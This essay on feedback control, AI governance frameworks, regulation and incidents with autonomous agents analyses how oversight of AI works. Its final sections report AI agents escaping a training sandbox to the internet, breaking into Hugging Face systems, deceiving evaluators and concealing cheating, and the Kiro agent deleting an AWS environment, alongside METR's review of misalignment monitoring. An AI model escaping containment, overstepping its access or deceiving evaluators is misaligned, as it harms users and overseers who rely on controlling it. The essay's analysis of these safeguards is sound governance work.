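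The retailer could copy this design. Suppose its essential variable is the number of refusals that staff overturn on appeal each week, and a program picks a new cost target at random whenever that number exceeds its limit of 20. Assume for simplicity that the agent pays the strongest claims first and that everyone it wrongly refuses appeals successfully.

| Target per claim | Claims paid | Valid claims refused | False claims paid |
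|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 500 | 200 | 0 |
| $24 | 600 | 100 | 0 |
| $28 | 700 | 0 | 0 |
| $32 | 800 | 0 | 100 |
| $36 | 900 | 0 | 200 |

The program will move off $20 and $24 and stop at whichever of the other three targets it tries first. It may well stop at $36 and pay 200 false claims a week, because an ultrastable system stops at any setting that keeps its essential variables within their limits, even if another setting would be better.

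This second loop can't change its own target, so somebody had to choose to count successful appeals and set the limit at 20. (Ashby set the homeostat's limits himself, and he thought heredity set an animal's.) The choice matters because if only one in ten wrongly refused customers appeals, the $20 target produces 20 successful appeals a week, which is within the limit, and nothing changes.

Chris Argyris, who studied how organisations learn, asked how people question choices like these. He and Donald Schön borrowed the idea of two loops from Ashby. In single-loop learning, people correct an error without questioning the aims and policies behind their actions. In double-loop learning, they also question those aims and policies. Argyris's *Double Loop Learning in Organizations* (1977) illustrates double-loop learning with a thermostat that could ask whether its setting was right.

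At the retailer, single-loop learning means finding a way to get the average back to $20. Raising the target to $28 is an improvement, but it still judges refunds by what they cost. A more searching question is whether to judge them by cost at all. The board could have staff investigate a sample of claims and count wrong decisions, and it would then have to decide how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose it treats refusing a valid claim as a times as bad as paying a false one for the same amount. If a claim has probability p of being valid, refusing it does expected harm in proportion to ap, and paying it does expected harm in proportion to 1 − p. The agent should therefore pay when ap > 1 − p, which means

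p > 1/(1 + a).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, a is 1 and the agent pays any claim that is more than 50% likely to be valid. If a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong payment, the agent pays any claim that is more than 25% likely to be valid. A customer whose claim is 40% likely to be valid gets nothing under the first rule and $40 under the second.

Data about past refunds can improve the estimate of p, but they can't determine a. The retailer could work out how much future business it loses from each wrong refusal, but then it would be judging refunds by money again.

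Argyris thought the main obstacle to double-loop learning was that people protect themselves and one another. He described a large company that gave up a product after losing more than $100 million on it. At least five people had known six years earlier that the product was a failure, but the information did not reach the top in a form that made anyone act on it. The retailer has the same weakness if its head of customer service earns a bonus for low refunds, because the person best placed to see that the target is wrong then has a reason to keep quiet.

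### Politics as an objection

Critics dispute the account given so far, in which choosing a goal looks like control one level up, with the board adjusting the manager's target as the manager adjusts the agent. They see choosing a goal as a different kind of activity. *Moving inside or outside?* (Smith and Stirling, 2006), a working paper about making technologies such as electricity supply sustainable, contrasts "steering as management" with "steering as politics".

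In the managerial picture, the people who govern stand outside the system. They collect everyone's views, assume that these fit together into a single account, identify the best option and bring everybody into line with it. In the political picture, the people who govern are inside the system, and the views don't fit together because people disagree about what the system is and what is wrong with it. For example, an electricity company thinks mainly about its customers, competitors and shareholders, while a household may see the same supply quite differently. Managerial learning means finding out whether an action worked, whereas political learning means working out what follows from describing the problem in one way or another.

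Smith and Stirling add, citing the economist Kenneth Arrow among others, that no method can reliably combine conflicting preferences into a single ordering of the options. For example, three directors who must choose a criterion for judging refunds might rank the options as follows.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Cost | Correct decisions | Speed |
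| Ben | Correct decisions | Speed | Cost |
| Carla | Speed | Cost | Correct decisions |

Two of the three prefer cost to correct decisions, two prefer correct decisions to speed, and two prefer speed to cost. If the chair has them vote first between cost and correct decisions, cost wins, then loses to speed. If they start with correct decisions against speed, cost wins the final vote. If they start with speed against cost, correct decisions win the final vote. The chair can therefore get any of the three results by choosing the order, and each would have a majority in the last vote.

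This is a serious problem for the idea that a board simply runs a higher loop, because a loop needs a target and these directors have no shared one until somebody settles how they will vote. More accurate information about their preferences would not help, since the table already gives them in full. Arrow proved more generally that, for three or more options, no rule based only on people's rankings can meet a short list of conditions that most people find reasonable.

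Groups can still reach decisions despite the theorem. Many groups have no such cycle, and Ana, Ben and Carla could bargain, or agree on a procedure before they know whom it favours. Smith and Stirling accept that decisions have to be made and that some descriptions of a problem are better than others. They claim that decisions of this sort remain provisional and involve power, and that people should be able to reopen them.

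In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) apply a similar argument to the design of AI systems. They distinguish uncertainty, which a system can reduce by learning, from indeterminacy, where there is no agreed standard for it to learn. The refund agent can learn how often people lie about cracked lamps, but not whether a faint scratch makes a lamp faulty if the shop and its customers have never agreed on that. Records of past decisions show only how people handled such cases without an agreed standard.

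Some of these decisions are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls hard choices, in which neither option is better and yet they aren't equal, a relation she calls parity. Suppose the board can either answer every customer within an hour or reduce wrong refusals from 3% to 1%, and can't say which is better. If the two were equal, a small improvement to one, such as answering within 55 minutes, should settle it. If the board is still as torn as before, the options probably weren't equal. A program can still pick one by comparing two numbers, but someone has to decide first how many minutes of waiting are worth one wrong refusal.

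Dobbe and his colleagues find such choices throughout the design of a system, even in the selection of data. If the agent ignores postcodes, it may miss a gang of fraudsters working from one street, but if it uses them, the gang's honest neighbours may wait longer for refunds. Testing the agent against a bad specification won't reveal that the specification is bad.

### The cybernetic reply

Dobbe and colleagues still turn to cybernetics because, in their view, it involves continually re-examining how actions relate to goals instead of assuming a fixed description of what people value. They define dissent as feedback that falls outside the range of what the designers have heard before and challenges the basis on which people had agreed. Designers should therefore give affected people ways to object while a system is still taking shape, and should keep open the option of not building it.

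They also distinguish exit, where a customer shops elsewhere, from voice, where she complains. Exit shows the retailer only a missing sale, while a complaint that the agent refused her because her kitchen was too dark for a clear photograph shows what to fix. A loop that tracks only whether customers come back doesn't distinguish a customer who left over the refusal from one who moved abroad.

Cybernetics can also treat governors as part of the system. "Second-order cybernetics" applies the idea of feedback to the people who design and study feedback systems, and Dobbe and his colleagues say they share its spirit. Even Smith and Stirling draw partly on Ashby's idea of requisite variety when they recommend keeping several technologies in use at once, so that a society has other responses when one fails.

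The reply is good advice about communication, since it shows why objections need a route to the board that bypasses the people they criticise, and why they must arrive in time to affect its decisions. But calling dissent feedback doesn't make responding to it a form of control. A thermostat can subtract its reading from its setting because both are temperatures. A customer who says that a shop shouldn't judge refunds by cost is objecting to the scale itself, so the shop has nothing to subtract. Somebody has to decide whether she is right, and others may dispute that person's authority to decide.

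The political view also has a practical weakness, because the agent needs a target before claims arrive on Monday morning. Smith and Stirling acknowledge this and quote the science-policy scholar Arie Rip on the "eternal tension" between fixing an approach in order to act and not yet understanding enough to fix the right one. A reasonable compromise is for the board to set a target for six months, say who may ask to reopen it sooner, and publish its reasons. The manager can then correct the agent every week without rearguing what refunds are for.

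### "Govern" and "manage" in the NIST framework

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses both words in its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. Version 1.0, published in January 2023, divides AI risk management into four functions.

| Function | What it covers | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Policies, responsibilities, training and a culture of attention to risk | The company records who may change the agent's target and who answers for the results |
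| Map | The system's purpose, its setting and the people it may affect | Staff list everyone who could lose from a wrong refusal |
| Measure | Tests and tracking of the risks | Reviewers estimate how many valid claims the agent refuses |
| Manage | Ranking the risks, spending resources on them and recovering from failures | Managers add reviewers, restrict the agent or switch it off |

NIST describes Govern as running through the other three functions, so the four are not steps in a sequence. In this framework, managing means dealing with risks that people have already identified and measured, which is much narrower than running a refund department. An organisation could manage those risks thoroughly while pursuing a bad purpose, as long as that purpose created no risk that it had agreed to count.

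NIST's division resembles the one in ISO/IEC 38507 but assigns some decisions differently. Under Govern, executive leaders take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, whereas in ISO/IEC 38507 the governing body above them is accountable. The organisation documents the system's intended purpose under Map. Manage covers the decision whether to go ahead with a system and the means of switching it off when its results don't fit its intended use. A retailer that left everything under Manage to its managers would therefore let them decide whether to launch the agent, so a board that wants to make that decision itself has to reserve it explicitly.

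The framework has itself become a political issue. Under one of the six parts of Govern in version 1.0, organisations should prioritise diversity, equity and inclusion in the teams that deal with AI risk. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to diversity, equity and inclusion, as well as to misinformation and climate change. Measuring how well the framework had worked could not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which harms an organisation should look for.

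## Public regulation as a feedback loop

A retailer can ignore NIST's framework, but it must obey a public authority, meaning a government body that makes or enforces rules. Public authorities also use feedback. They set a rule, check whether companies follow it, and act against those that don't.

### Deutsch's *The Nerves of Government*

The political scientist Karl Deutsch began teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1943 and came to apply Wiener's ideas to the state. As Seibel (2012) recounts in *Berechnendes Regieren* ("governing by calculation"), Deutsch thought that models of politics still relied mainly on machines people had known by 1850. In *The Nerves of Government* (1963) he described governments and political parties as networks for deciding and steering, which depend on communication. His loop has four stages:

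1. "Receptors" collect information about the state's surroundings.
2. Officials analyse and filter it.
3. A decision centre compares it with the government's memory of what earlier actions achieved, and issues instructions.
4. The results return to the receptors as new information, so the government can check whether its action worked.

Deutsch's main claim was that a state can't survive for long if something blocks or misdirects its learning. Concentrated power can do this, because rulers who can override everyone become less sensitive to what is happening around them. He suggested that the history of revolutions could be written as a history of overthrown governments with poor internal information. This is plausible but hard to test, since after any revolution somebody can find a warning that the ruler missed. A government may also know what is wrong but lack the money to fix it.

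According to Powell's *An Analysis of Congressional Process* (1985), Deutsch thought governments needed a way to correct errors and also a "creative intelligence function", the ability to invent and carry out new policies for new conditions. Legislators writing the first laws on AI agents need this ability more than a faster feedback loop, because they have no existing standard to return to.

Political scientists received the book enthusiastically, but Western governments of the 1970s made little direct use of it. Seibel attributes this to a lack of agreement on how to define targets such as happiness or prosperity, and where to set them. The only advice that followed from the theory itself was that a state should preserve and extend its ability to learn.

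### The three parts of regulation

*The Government of Risk* (2001), by Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin, compares how governments regulate different risks, applying the idea of control to something narrower than a whole state. It divides regulation into setting standards, gathering information and changing behaviour, which correspond to the thermostat's setting, the thermometer and the furnace in a heated house. Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review* (2019) praises the book for looking beyond the written standards to the other two parts, where regulation happens in practice.

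Suppose a government wants online shops to pay valid refunds. Its scheme can fail in three ways:

- **It has no standard.** Officials collect thousands of complaints but can't say how many wrong refusals are too many.
- **It has no information.** The law limits wrong refusals to 1% of valid claims, but nobody examines the claims. A shop that refuses 700 valid claims and closes every complaint appears to be doing well.
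- **It can't change behaviour.** Inspectors find the 700 customers, publish a report, and the shop keeps their $28,000.

A scheme with a part missing may seem to work for a while, because many shops would pay valid claims anyway. But the government is then relying on an open loop, and without information it can't tell when shops stop complying.

Different bodies can do the three jobs. A parliament may set the standard, a journalist may discover the refusals, and a court may order repayment. The journalist's evidence is useful to the court only if it shows a breach of the standard parliament set.

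Regulation also creates a risk for the people who run it. An article in Risk&Regulation (2006) treats regulation as a control system that must deal with its own failures, and connects risks to society with risks to the institutions that manage them. An official who fears blame may prefer a target that is easy to show the public, such as the share of reports that arrive on time, even if it is a poor measure of whether AI systems are harming anyone.

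### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in certain products and AI used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring. A shop's refund agent probably wouldn't be covered by the list, but the same model probably would be if the shop used it to choose which job applicants to interview.

The provider of a high-risk system must identify and reduce the system's risks, and design it so that people can understand it, intervene in its operation and override it. After the system goes on sale, the provider must monitor it under a written plan and report serious incidents. On paper, the Act contains all three parts of regulation.

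Most of this loop is not yet running. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the start of the risk-management and human-oversight duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. Incident reporting formally became mandatory in August 2026, but only for high-risk systems, and the rules defining most of those systems take effect later. The first compulsory reports are therefore unlikely before December 2027.

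Older systems may escape for longer. The high-risk duties apply to a system already on the market at the relevant start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring agent that went on sale in November 2027 and never changed could therefore run for years without its provider owing anybody an incident report. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.)

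The Act also lacks much of its technical detail. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, European standards bodies missed deadlines of April and August 2025 for the standards on high-risk systems. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. A company can comply without the standards, but it has to work out for itself how the Act's general duties apply to a particular system.

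Once the feedback loop is running, the time limits for incident reports will be short. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, gives the general limit as 15 days after the company becomes aware of a serious incident, or 10 days if a death may be involved. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 73* lets a company submit an incomplete report within these limits and complete it later, which is sensible because an early warning is often more useful than a late explanation. Freshfields, another law firm, notes that national authorities must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report.

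When the same company makes both a general-purpose AI model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office usually receives the reports and enforces the rules. It can inspect premises, demand access to the system, order corrections and impose fines. Enforcement can take longer, however, because when a national authority suspects a breach and asks the AI Office to step in, the office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers.

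### State laws in the United States

Three American states have passed laws for large developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The New York law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

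| Rule | What it senses | How fast | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU risk management and human oversight | Risks in the design, and errors that a person notices in use | Throughout the system's life, once the duties begin | The design, or a single decision that a person overrides |
| EU monitoring after sale | The performance data named in the company's plan | As the plan provides | The provider's own corrections |
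| EU incident reports | Serious incidents that the company knows about | 2, 10 or 15 days | Authorities can order corrections, impose fines or take a system off the market |
| California SB 53 | Safety incidents, and warnings from staff protected as whistleblowers | 15 days for incidents | The state can seek fines |
| New York RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
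| Illinois SB 315 | What an independent auditor finds | Once a year from 2028 | The developer and the state get findings to act on |

New York's reporting limit is one-fifth as long as California's, but the total delay between harm and report can differ much less, because a company can report only an incident it has discovered. If a fault harms people for six months before the developer notices, the report is due about 183 days after the harm began under New York's 72-hour rule and about 195 days after under California's 15-day rule. Finding the fault a month earlier would save more time than the 12 days gained by moving from California's limit to New York's.

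A reporting duty may discourage a company from looking for faults, since it will have less to report if it looks less hard. California's protection for whistleblowers helps because it gives the state information that managers might prefer not to have. An auditor with the right to look for incidents the company had missed would also help.

### How quickly an audit goes out of date

The usefulness of a yearly audit depends partly on how much AI changes in a year. METR measures this with a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR found that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Over T months they therefore grow by a factor of

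2^(T/3.6).

For T = 12, the exponent is about 3.33 and the factor is about 10. METR found that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours in its newer, harder set. If the trend continued, models could manage tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by the next audit a year later. Auditing every three months would reduce the growth between audits to a factor of about 1.8. The time horizon would more than double even in the AI Office's four months for answering a request.

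This is a strong reason not to rely on last year's finding that a model couldn't do something dangerous, but it doesn't mean that AI becomes ten times as dangerous between audits. A longer time horizon on software tasks may make no difference to an agent that settles a refund in two minutes, and a company may improve its safeguards during the same year. The trend may also slow down.

An audit of the organisation stays useful for longer than a test of its models. If the auditor finds that nobody on the Saturday shift has permission to press the hold button, the company can fix that problem, and will probably still benefit when the next model arrives. It would make sense to audit a developer's staff, records and lines of authority on a fixed date, and to test its models whenever a new one appears or an existing one gains new powers.

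### An agent that chooses its own path

Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a periodic audit alone is the wrong kind of oversight for a group of AI agents. The agents choose their own sequences of actions, so they keep producing new behaviour, while the audit acts once. Janssen bases this argument on Ashby's law of requisite variety, but calls it an application of the law, not a proof.

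Counting audits against behaviours doesn't show that the audits must fail, because an annual audit could lead to one rule that blocks thousands of different bad payments, such as a ban on refunding any order twice. The practical conclusion still holds because of timing. If an agent finds a new way to break the rules in February and the auditor comes in December, the audit can't stop the agent in March.

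Keeping a record of every action doesn't fully solve this problem. Suppose a court wants to know whether an employee could have stopped a particular refund. The agent's log shows that it ordered the payment at 11:42 p.m. and that the payment was within its limit. A supervisor may have been logged in with ten minutes to press the hold button, or nobody may have been on duty. If the log records only the agent's actions, it would be identical in both cases, so the court couldn't answer the question from the log alone, however well the company protected it against tampering.

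Janssen concludes that a record can support a legal finding of this kind only if it classifies events in legal terms, for example by marking certain data as protected. It must also record the relation the finding depends on, such as who had authority at that moment or which message drew on which file.

The relation matters especially when several agents work together. In Janssen's example, one agent at a firm is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and another is allowed to message the firm's traders. The firm breaks the rules only if information from the documents reaches the traders, and two separate lists of permitted actions won't show whether it did.

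The argument is logically sound, but partly because Janssen defines the basic log as lacking the necessary information. Companies may already keep better records than that, and Janssen acknowledges that the criterion may be trivial if they do. A record that meets the criterion can also still be false or incomplete. Janssen has planned an experiment in which three panels of experts would answer the same questions from basic logs, from logs that also show where information came from, or from records with both the legal categories and the relations, but he has not reported results.

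The AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but Janssen finds that this duty does not plainly require them to record legal categories or relations. A company could therefore comply with the duty and still be unable to show from its logs that anyone could have intervened.

### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic shows what an outside evaluator can find and how much that depends on access. In October 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend.

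METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

This makes the reassuring conclusion short-lived, because it rests mainly on what the models can't do, and that is what is changing fastest. Each new model therefore requires a new judgement. Better safeguards could keep the risk low as the models improved, but METR found the evidence for them weak.

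METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company may have good reason to withhold such examples, since they could help people evade its monitoring, so giving an independent evaluator access is a reasonable compromise. But the public then has to trust the evaluator, and can't check whether the company showed the evaluator everything relevant.

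In the terms of Hood and colleagues, METR gathers information. It doesn't set the legal standard for acceptable risk, and it can't order Anthropic to change its monitoring or delay a model. The review can change behaviour only if Anthropic, its customers or a public authority acts on it.

### Can anyone steer a society?

Mayntz's *Steering* describes how West German political scientists in the 1960s adopted the word *Steuerung* (steering) as a translation of "control", partly from cybernetics. Confidence in planning was high at the time, but many reforms failed. Researchers found that governments had lacked data, misunderstood causes, chosen the wrong legal tools or run out of money. Local officials had sometimes carried out policies badly, and powerful groups had resisted them. Each of these is a fault in some part of a control loop, so a cyberneticist could answer that governments needed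 better loops.

Other critics thought a better loop wouldn't help. The physicist Heinz von Foerster distinguished first-order cybernetics, the study of observed systems, from second-order cybernetics, the study of observing systems. A society falls under the second because the people in it observe the government that observes them. A company can read the definition of a reportable incident and rearrange its work so that fewer events meet it, which a furnace can't do with a thermostat's settings.

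The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann denied that society has a steering centre at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Modern society consists of separate systems, such as politics, law, science and the economy.
2. Each system deals with events in its own terms. Courts sort them into legal and illegal, while businesses consider what pays.
3. An event in one system therefore affects another only in the second system's terms. To a business, a new law may be mainly a new cost.
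4. So politics can disturb the economy, but the economy's own workings determine what happens next.

A fine may be too small to change a developer's behavior. Suppose a developer would save $3 million a year by ignoring a safety rule, and the most it risks is a single fine of $1 million. If its managers consider only money, they will break the rule and treat the fine as a business expense.

But a government can make ignoring a rule more expensive than obeying it. Under the amended AI Act, once the AI Office has ordered a company to comply, it can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for every day it refuses. For the same developer, the maximum would be about $68,000 a day, while ignoring the rule saves about $8,000 a day. The managers will now obey, though they still think only about money. The AI Office has predicted their response well enough to get the result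 it wanted, without determining how they think.

Mayntz argues that even when governments leave an industry to write its own rules, they normally keep the right to approve those rules or to legislate if the results are poor. Political scientists call this the "shadow of hierarchy", and under it companies compromise among themselves partly to avoid having worse terms imposed on them. Mayntz adds that setting the legal framework and managing negotiations can work better than giving orders.

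Chin and colleagues reach a similar position by defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their view, governments and schoolteachers can be in control without the physical interventions that engineering definitions require. A thermostat also controls a house's temperature without determining everything in the house. It adjusts the heating, measures the response and adjusts the heating again.

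Shaping conditions is a form of control when somebody chooses a result, checks whether it has come about, and adjusts the conditions if it hasn't. A government that passes a law and never checks its effects is governing, because it has set a limit, but it isn't controlling anything. Luhmann's objection is much stronger against broad aims, such as making AI benefit society, because people disagree about what to measure and every industry responds in its own way. Mayntz accepts much of this and concludes that the world is now so complex that forcing a process to a defined end is an illusion.

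She also criticises theories of steering for assuming that governments want to solve public problems, when politicians also want to keep power. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties shows why it matters whose information reaches them. Legislators learned that standards were late and that compliance was more burdensome than expected, and this feedback led them to postpone the duties. The companies that would bear the compliance costs could report them before the duties began, but the incident reports that might have shown harm from the delay had not yet started to arrive.

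## Control, management and governance of autonomous AI agents

Laws like these assume that a company can control its own AI agents. This is harder when an agent chooses intermediate goals on the way to the goal that people gave it. Suppose the retailer tells its refund agent to clear all overdue claims by Friday. The agent may try to get the courier's records sooner by sending the courier's staff 200 emails. It may also merge claims that look alike, so that two customers with cracked lamps share one refund. The retailer did not ask for either action and might never have thought to forbid them.

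An agent that works for longer chooses more of these steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that persistence helps a model solve hard, open-ended problems but also gives it more chances to do something unwanted. During limited internal use of one such model, OpenAI saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. It paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

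Companies have always had this problem with employees. Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that sets a driver's route and schedule but can't steer the truck for him. If he steals the truck and the parcels, the company has lost control of him, though he is still in control of his own actions. Stricter rules would make theft harder, but they would also leave him less able to deal with a closed road. A company faces the same choice with the refund agent. If the agent may write only to the customer, it can't pester the courier or ask what happened to the lamp.

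Chin and colleagues describe how an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote an Amazon Web Services environment in December 2025, causing an outage of more than 13 hours. They class this as an AI resetting some of the company's goals. It seems simpler to say that Amazon's goals stayed the same and the agent chose a destructive way to pursue its task. If so, the obvious remedy is to stop agents from deleting things without permission, whatever their goals.

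### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin and colleagues define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. Control in this sense depends on what people can achieve, not on what they can make a machine do. They exclude results that would have happened anyway, such as tomorrow's sunrise, and results that depend on luck, such as winning the lottery.

They distinguish the entity that sets a goal from the system it uses to reach it. In their notation, f(g, s) = yes if the system s can reliably achieve a plausible goal g. An entity is in control of a goal g if f(g, s) = yes for at least one system s available to it. The retailer may therefore be in control of one goal and not another. Its payment system can ensure that no order is refunded twice, but the retailer may have no system that can ensure that every valid claim is refunded.

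The framework has four requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning | How the retailer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Setting and resetting goals | The entity can choose goals, and replace those that have failed or no longer serve their purpose | The board can't agree on what refunds are for |
| A control loop | The system senses what is happening, decides what to do and acts | The agent never learns whether the bank accepted a payment |
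| Requisite variety | The system has enough responses, and uses them | The agent can only pay or decline, so it can't help a customer who needs a new lamp |
| Goal alignment | The goals of the parts serve the goals of the whole where they meet | One manager hires reviewers while another dismisses them to save money |

Chin and colleagues cite the good regulator theorem to support the claim that decision-makers must have a good model of their surroundings. The theorem proves much less than that, but the framework doesn't depend on it, because people with bad information tend to make bad decisions.

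A more serious difficulty with this definition is that people can stay in control by wanting less. Suppose the retailer wanted to pay every valid claim, found that its agent couldn't do it, and settled for closing every complaint. It would again be achieving its goal. Chin and colleagues partly answer this by placing goals in a hierarchy, with broad ideals at the top, and counting it as a loss of control when a new goal undermines a higher one. By this test, a retailer that still believed in treating customers fairly would have lost control. One that had given up that ideal as well would not, so the definition can't always distinguish people who have kept control from people who have stopped caring about what they lost.

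### Losing control when no AI gains it

Discussions of "loss of control" usually concern an AI that escapes human oversight or takes power. Chin and colleagues argue that people can also lose control without an AI gaining it. An AI system may weaken the people who rely on it or fill their surroundings with more than they can handle.

A set of randomised trials gives some evidence that using an AI assistant can weaken people's ability to work without it. People worked on fraction problems with an assistant until the experimenters removed it without warning. They then solved 57% of the problems in a test, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. This shows a short-term effect on one kind of task, and people might have prepared if they had known they would lose the assistant.

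The payments company Klarna is an example from business. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and took less than two minutes on routine queries that had taken people eleven. Klarna cut back on hiring, and service then got worse, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive conceded that the company had gone too far and began hiring again. Klarna had lost some of its ability to deal with difficult customers, even though the assistant had not taken over anything. Its management could still notice the problem and change course, so by the same framework the company kept control at a higher level.

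An organisation's surroundings can also become too much for it to handle. Suppose the retailer's staff can check 500 of the 1,000 claims that arrive each week. If fraudsters start using AI to write claims and forge photographs, and 10,000 claims arrive each week, the same staff can check only 5%. This can happen even though no AI is trying to run the shop and each fraudster's AI is doing what the fraudster wants. Chin and colleagues point to courts that face a similar problem with fake evidence, which is much easier to generate than to check.

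Chin and colleagues use "loss of control" broadly enough to include missing a train, so saying that AI has caused a loss of control, without further detail, could mean almost anything. They accept this, and say that one must always ask who has lost control and at what level. Their framework is therefore better for finding out what went wrong in a company than for deciding when a law should apply, since a law would need to specify how much loss is too much.

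### Stopping an agent and knowing what to ask of it

The ISO/IEC standard uses a narrower definition, under which an AI system is controllable if an authorised person or another outside controller can observe and change its states.

In one case, the retailer has dismissed everyone who used to settle refunds. Two years later, the hold button and the off switch still work. A supplier then changes the glass in its lamps, and customers start to complain of hairline cracks. Nobody left at the shop knows which cracks matter or what a fair decision would be, so nobody can tell the agent what to do. The agent is still controllable under the standard, but under Chin and colleagues' definition the retailer has lost control of fair refunds because it can no longer set a sensible goal. It still controls a smaller goal, which is to make no more payments that night.

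In the other case, the off switch has failed and the agent ignores new instructions, but it still pays every valid claim and no others. The agent isn't controllable under the standard. For Chin and colleagues, however, people need control over the things they care about, not necessarily over the AI system, so the retailer is in control of this goal for as long as the agent reliably achieves it. But the retailer can't choose a different goal. If the lamps turn out to be a fire hazard and the retailer wants to refund every buyer, the agent will keep waiting for claims.

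It is also hard to call such an agent reliable. Suppose that each week there is a 1% chance that it starts doing something the retailer doesn't want. The chance that this happens at least once in a year is 1 − 0.99^52, or about 41%. A working off switch would let the retailer stop the behavior that day, when it would otherwise continue. The switch therefore helps make good results reliable, even if the retailer never uses it.

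The two definitions are compatible because the standard describes the agent, while Chin and colleagues describe the people who depend on it. An engineer can test whether an agent stops when told to, but finding out whether the retailer is in control also requires asking the board what it wants and whether it could change its mind.

### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

On 20 September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run reached the public internet, although its task was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web. According to the Chinese news report *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练* (吴, 2026), the company's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes. People began reviewing it three minutes later and ended the run after two and a half hours.

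IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it first stopped the affected run and later decided to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, as well as any use of them with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

Stopping a run is a form of control. OpenAI now has a central system that can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time people take to notice a problem and give the order. In September the alert came quickly but the stop did not, and the timings alone don't show how much of the two and a half hours people spent deciding. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), OpenAI's kill switch failed, which would mean the mechanism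 caused at least some of the delay. A 35-second switch would have ended the run within 19 minutes of the breach if the reviewers had given the order as soon as they saw the alert, but it would have helped much less if they had needed two hours to decide.

A rule can shorten the time people take to decide whether to stop a training run. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes one that OpenAI announced in August, after an earlier pause. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run at once. The run therefore stops by default unless someone can justify continuing. Applied to the September alert, the rule would have ended the run within about 45 minutes, unless staff had wrongly dismissed the alert. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI went further in November,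 and a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. People made the decision to stop in advance, accepting that false alarms will sometimes interrupt training.

The wider pause was a different kind of decision because it stopped work that had not set off this alert. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Setting that condition was governance because it limited what the company's own researchers could do. Management included arranging for people to confirm the repair and to attack the system to find other weaknesses.

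OpenAI also judged for itself whether it had met the condition. It was under pressure from lawmakers and experts, and hours before announcing the pause it had disclosed that some of its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. But President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an advisory group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, top management approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees management's decisions. If the same arrangement applied to the pause, the people responsible for the company's progress also decided when it was safe to continue, and the committee was the main check on them.

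The third part of OpenAI's response concerned future training. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's safety case for the September run depended on the assumptions that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident disproved the assumption about access, but the alert supported the one about monitoring.

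Using more than one safeguard reduces the risk of an unnoticed breach. If network restrictions fail in one run in 100 and monitoring misses one breach in ten, an unnoticed breach happens in one run in 1,000, provided the failures are independent. They may not be, because an agent capable of finding a gap in the restrictions may also be better at hiding. OpenAI agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face in the incident that led to the summer pause, and 吴 reports that they also deceived evaluators and tried to conceal cheating.

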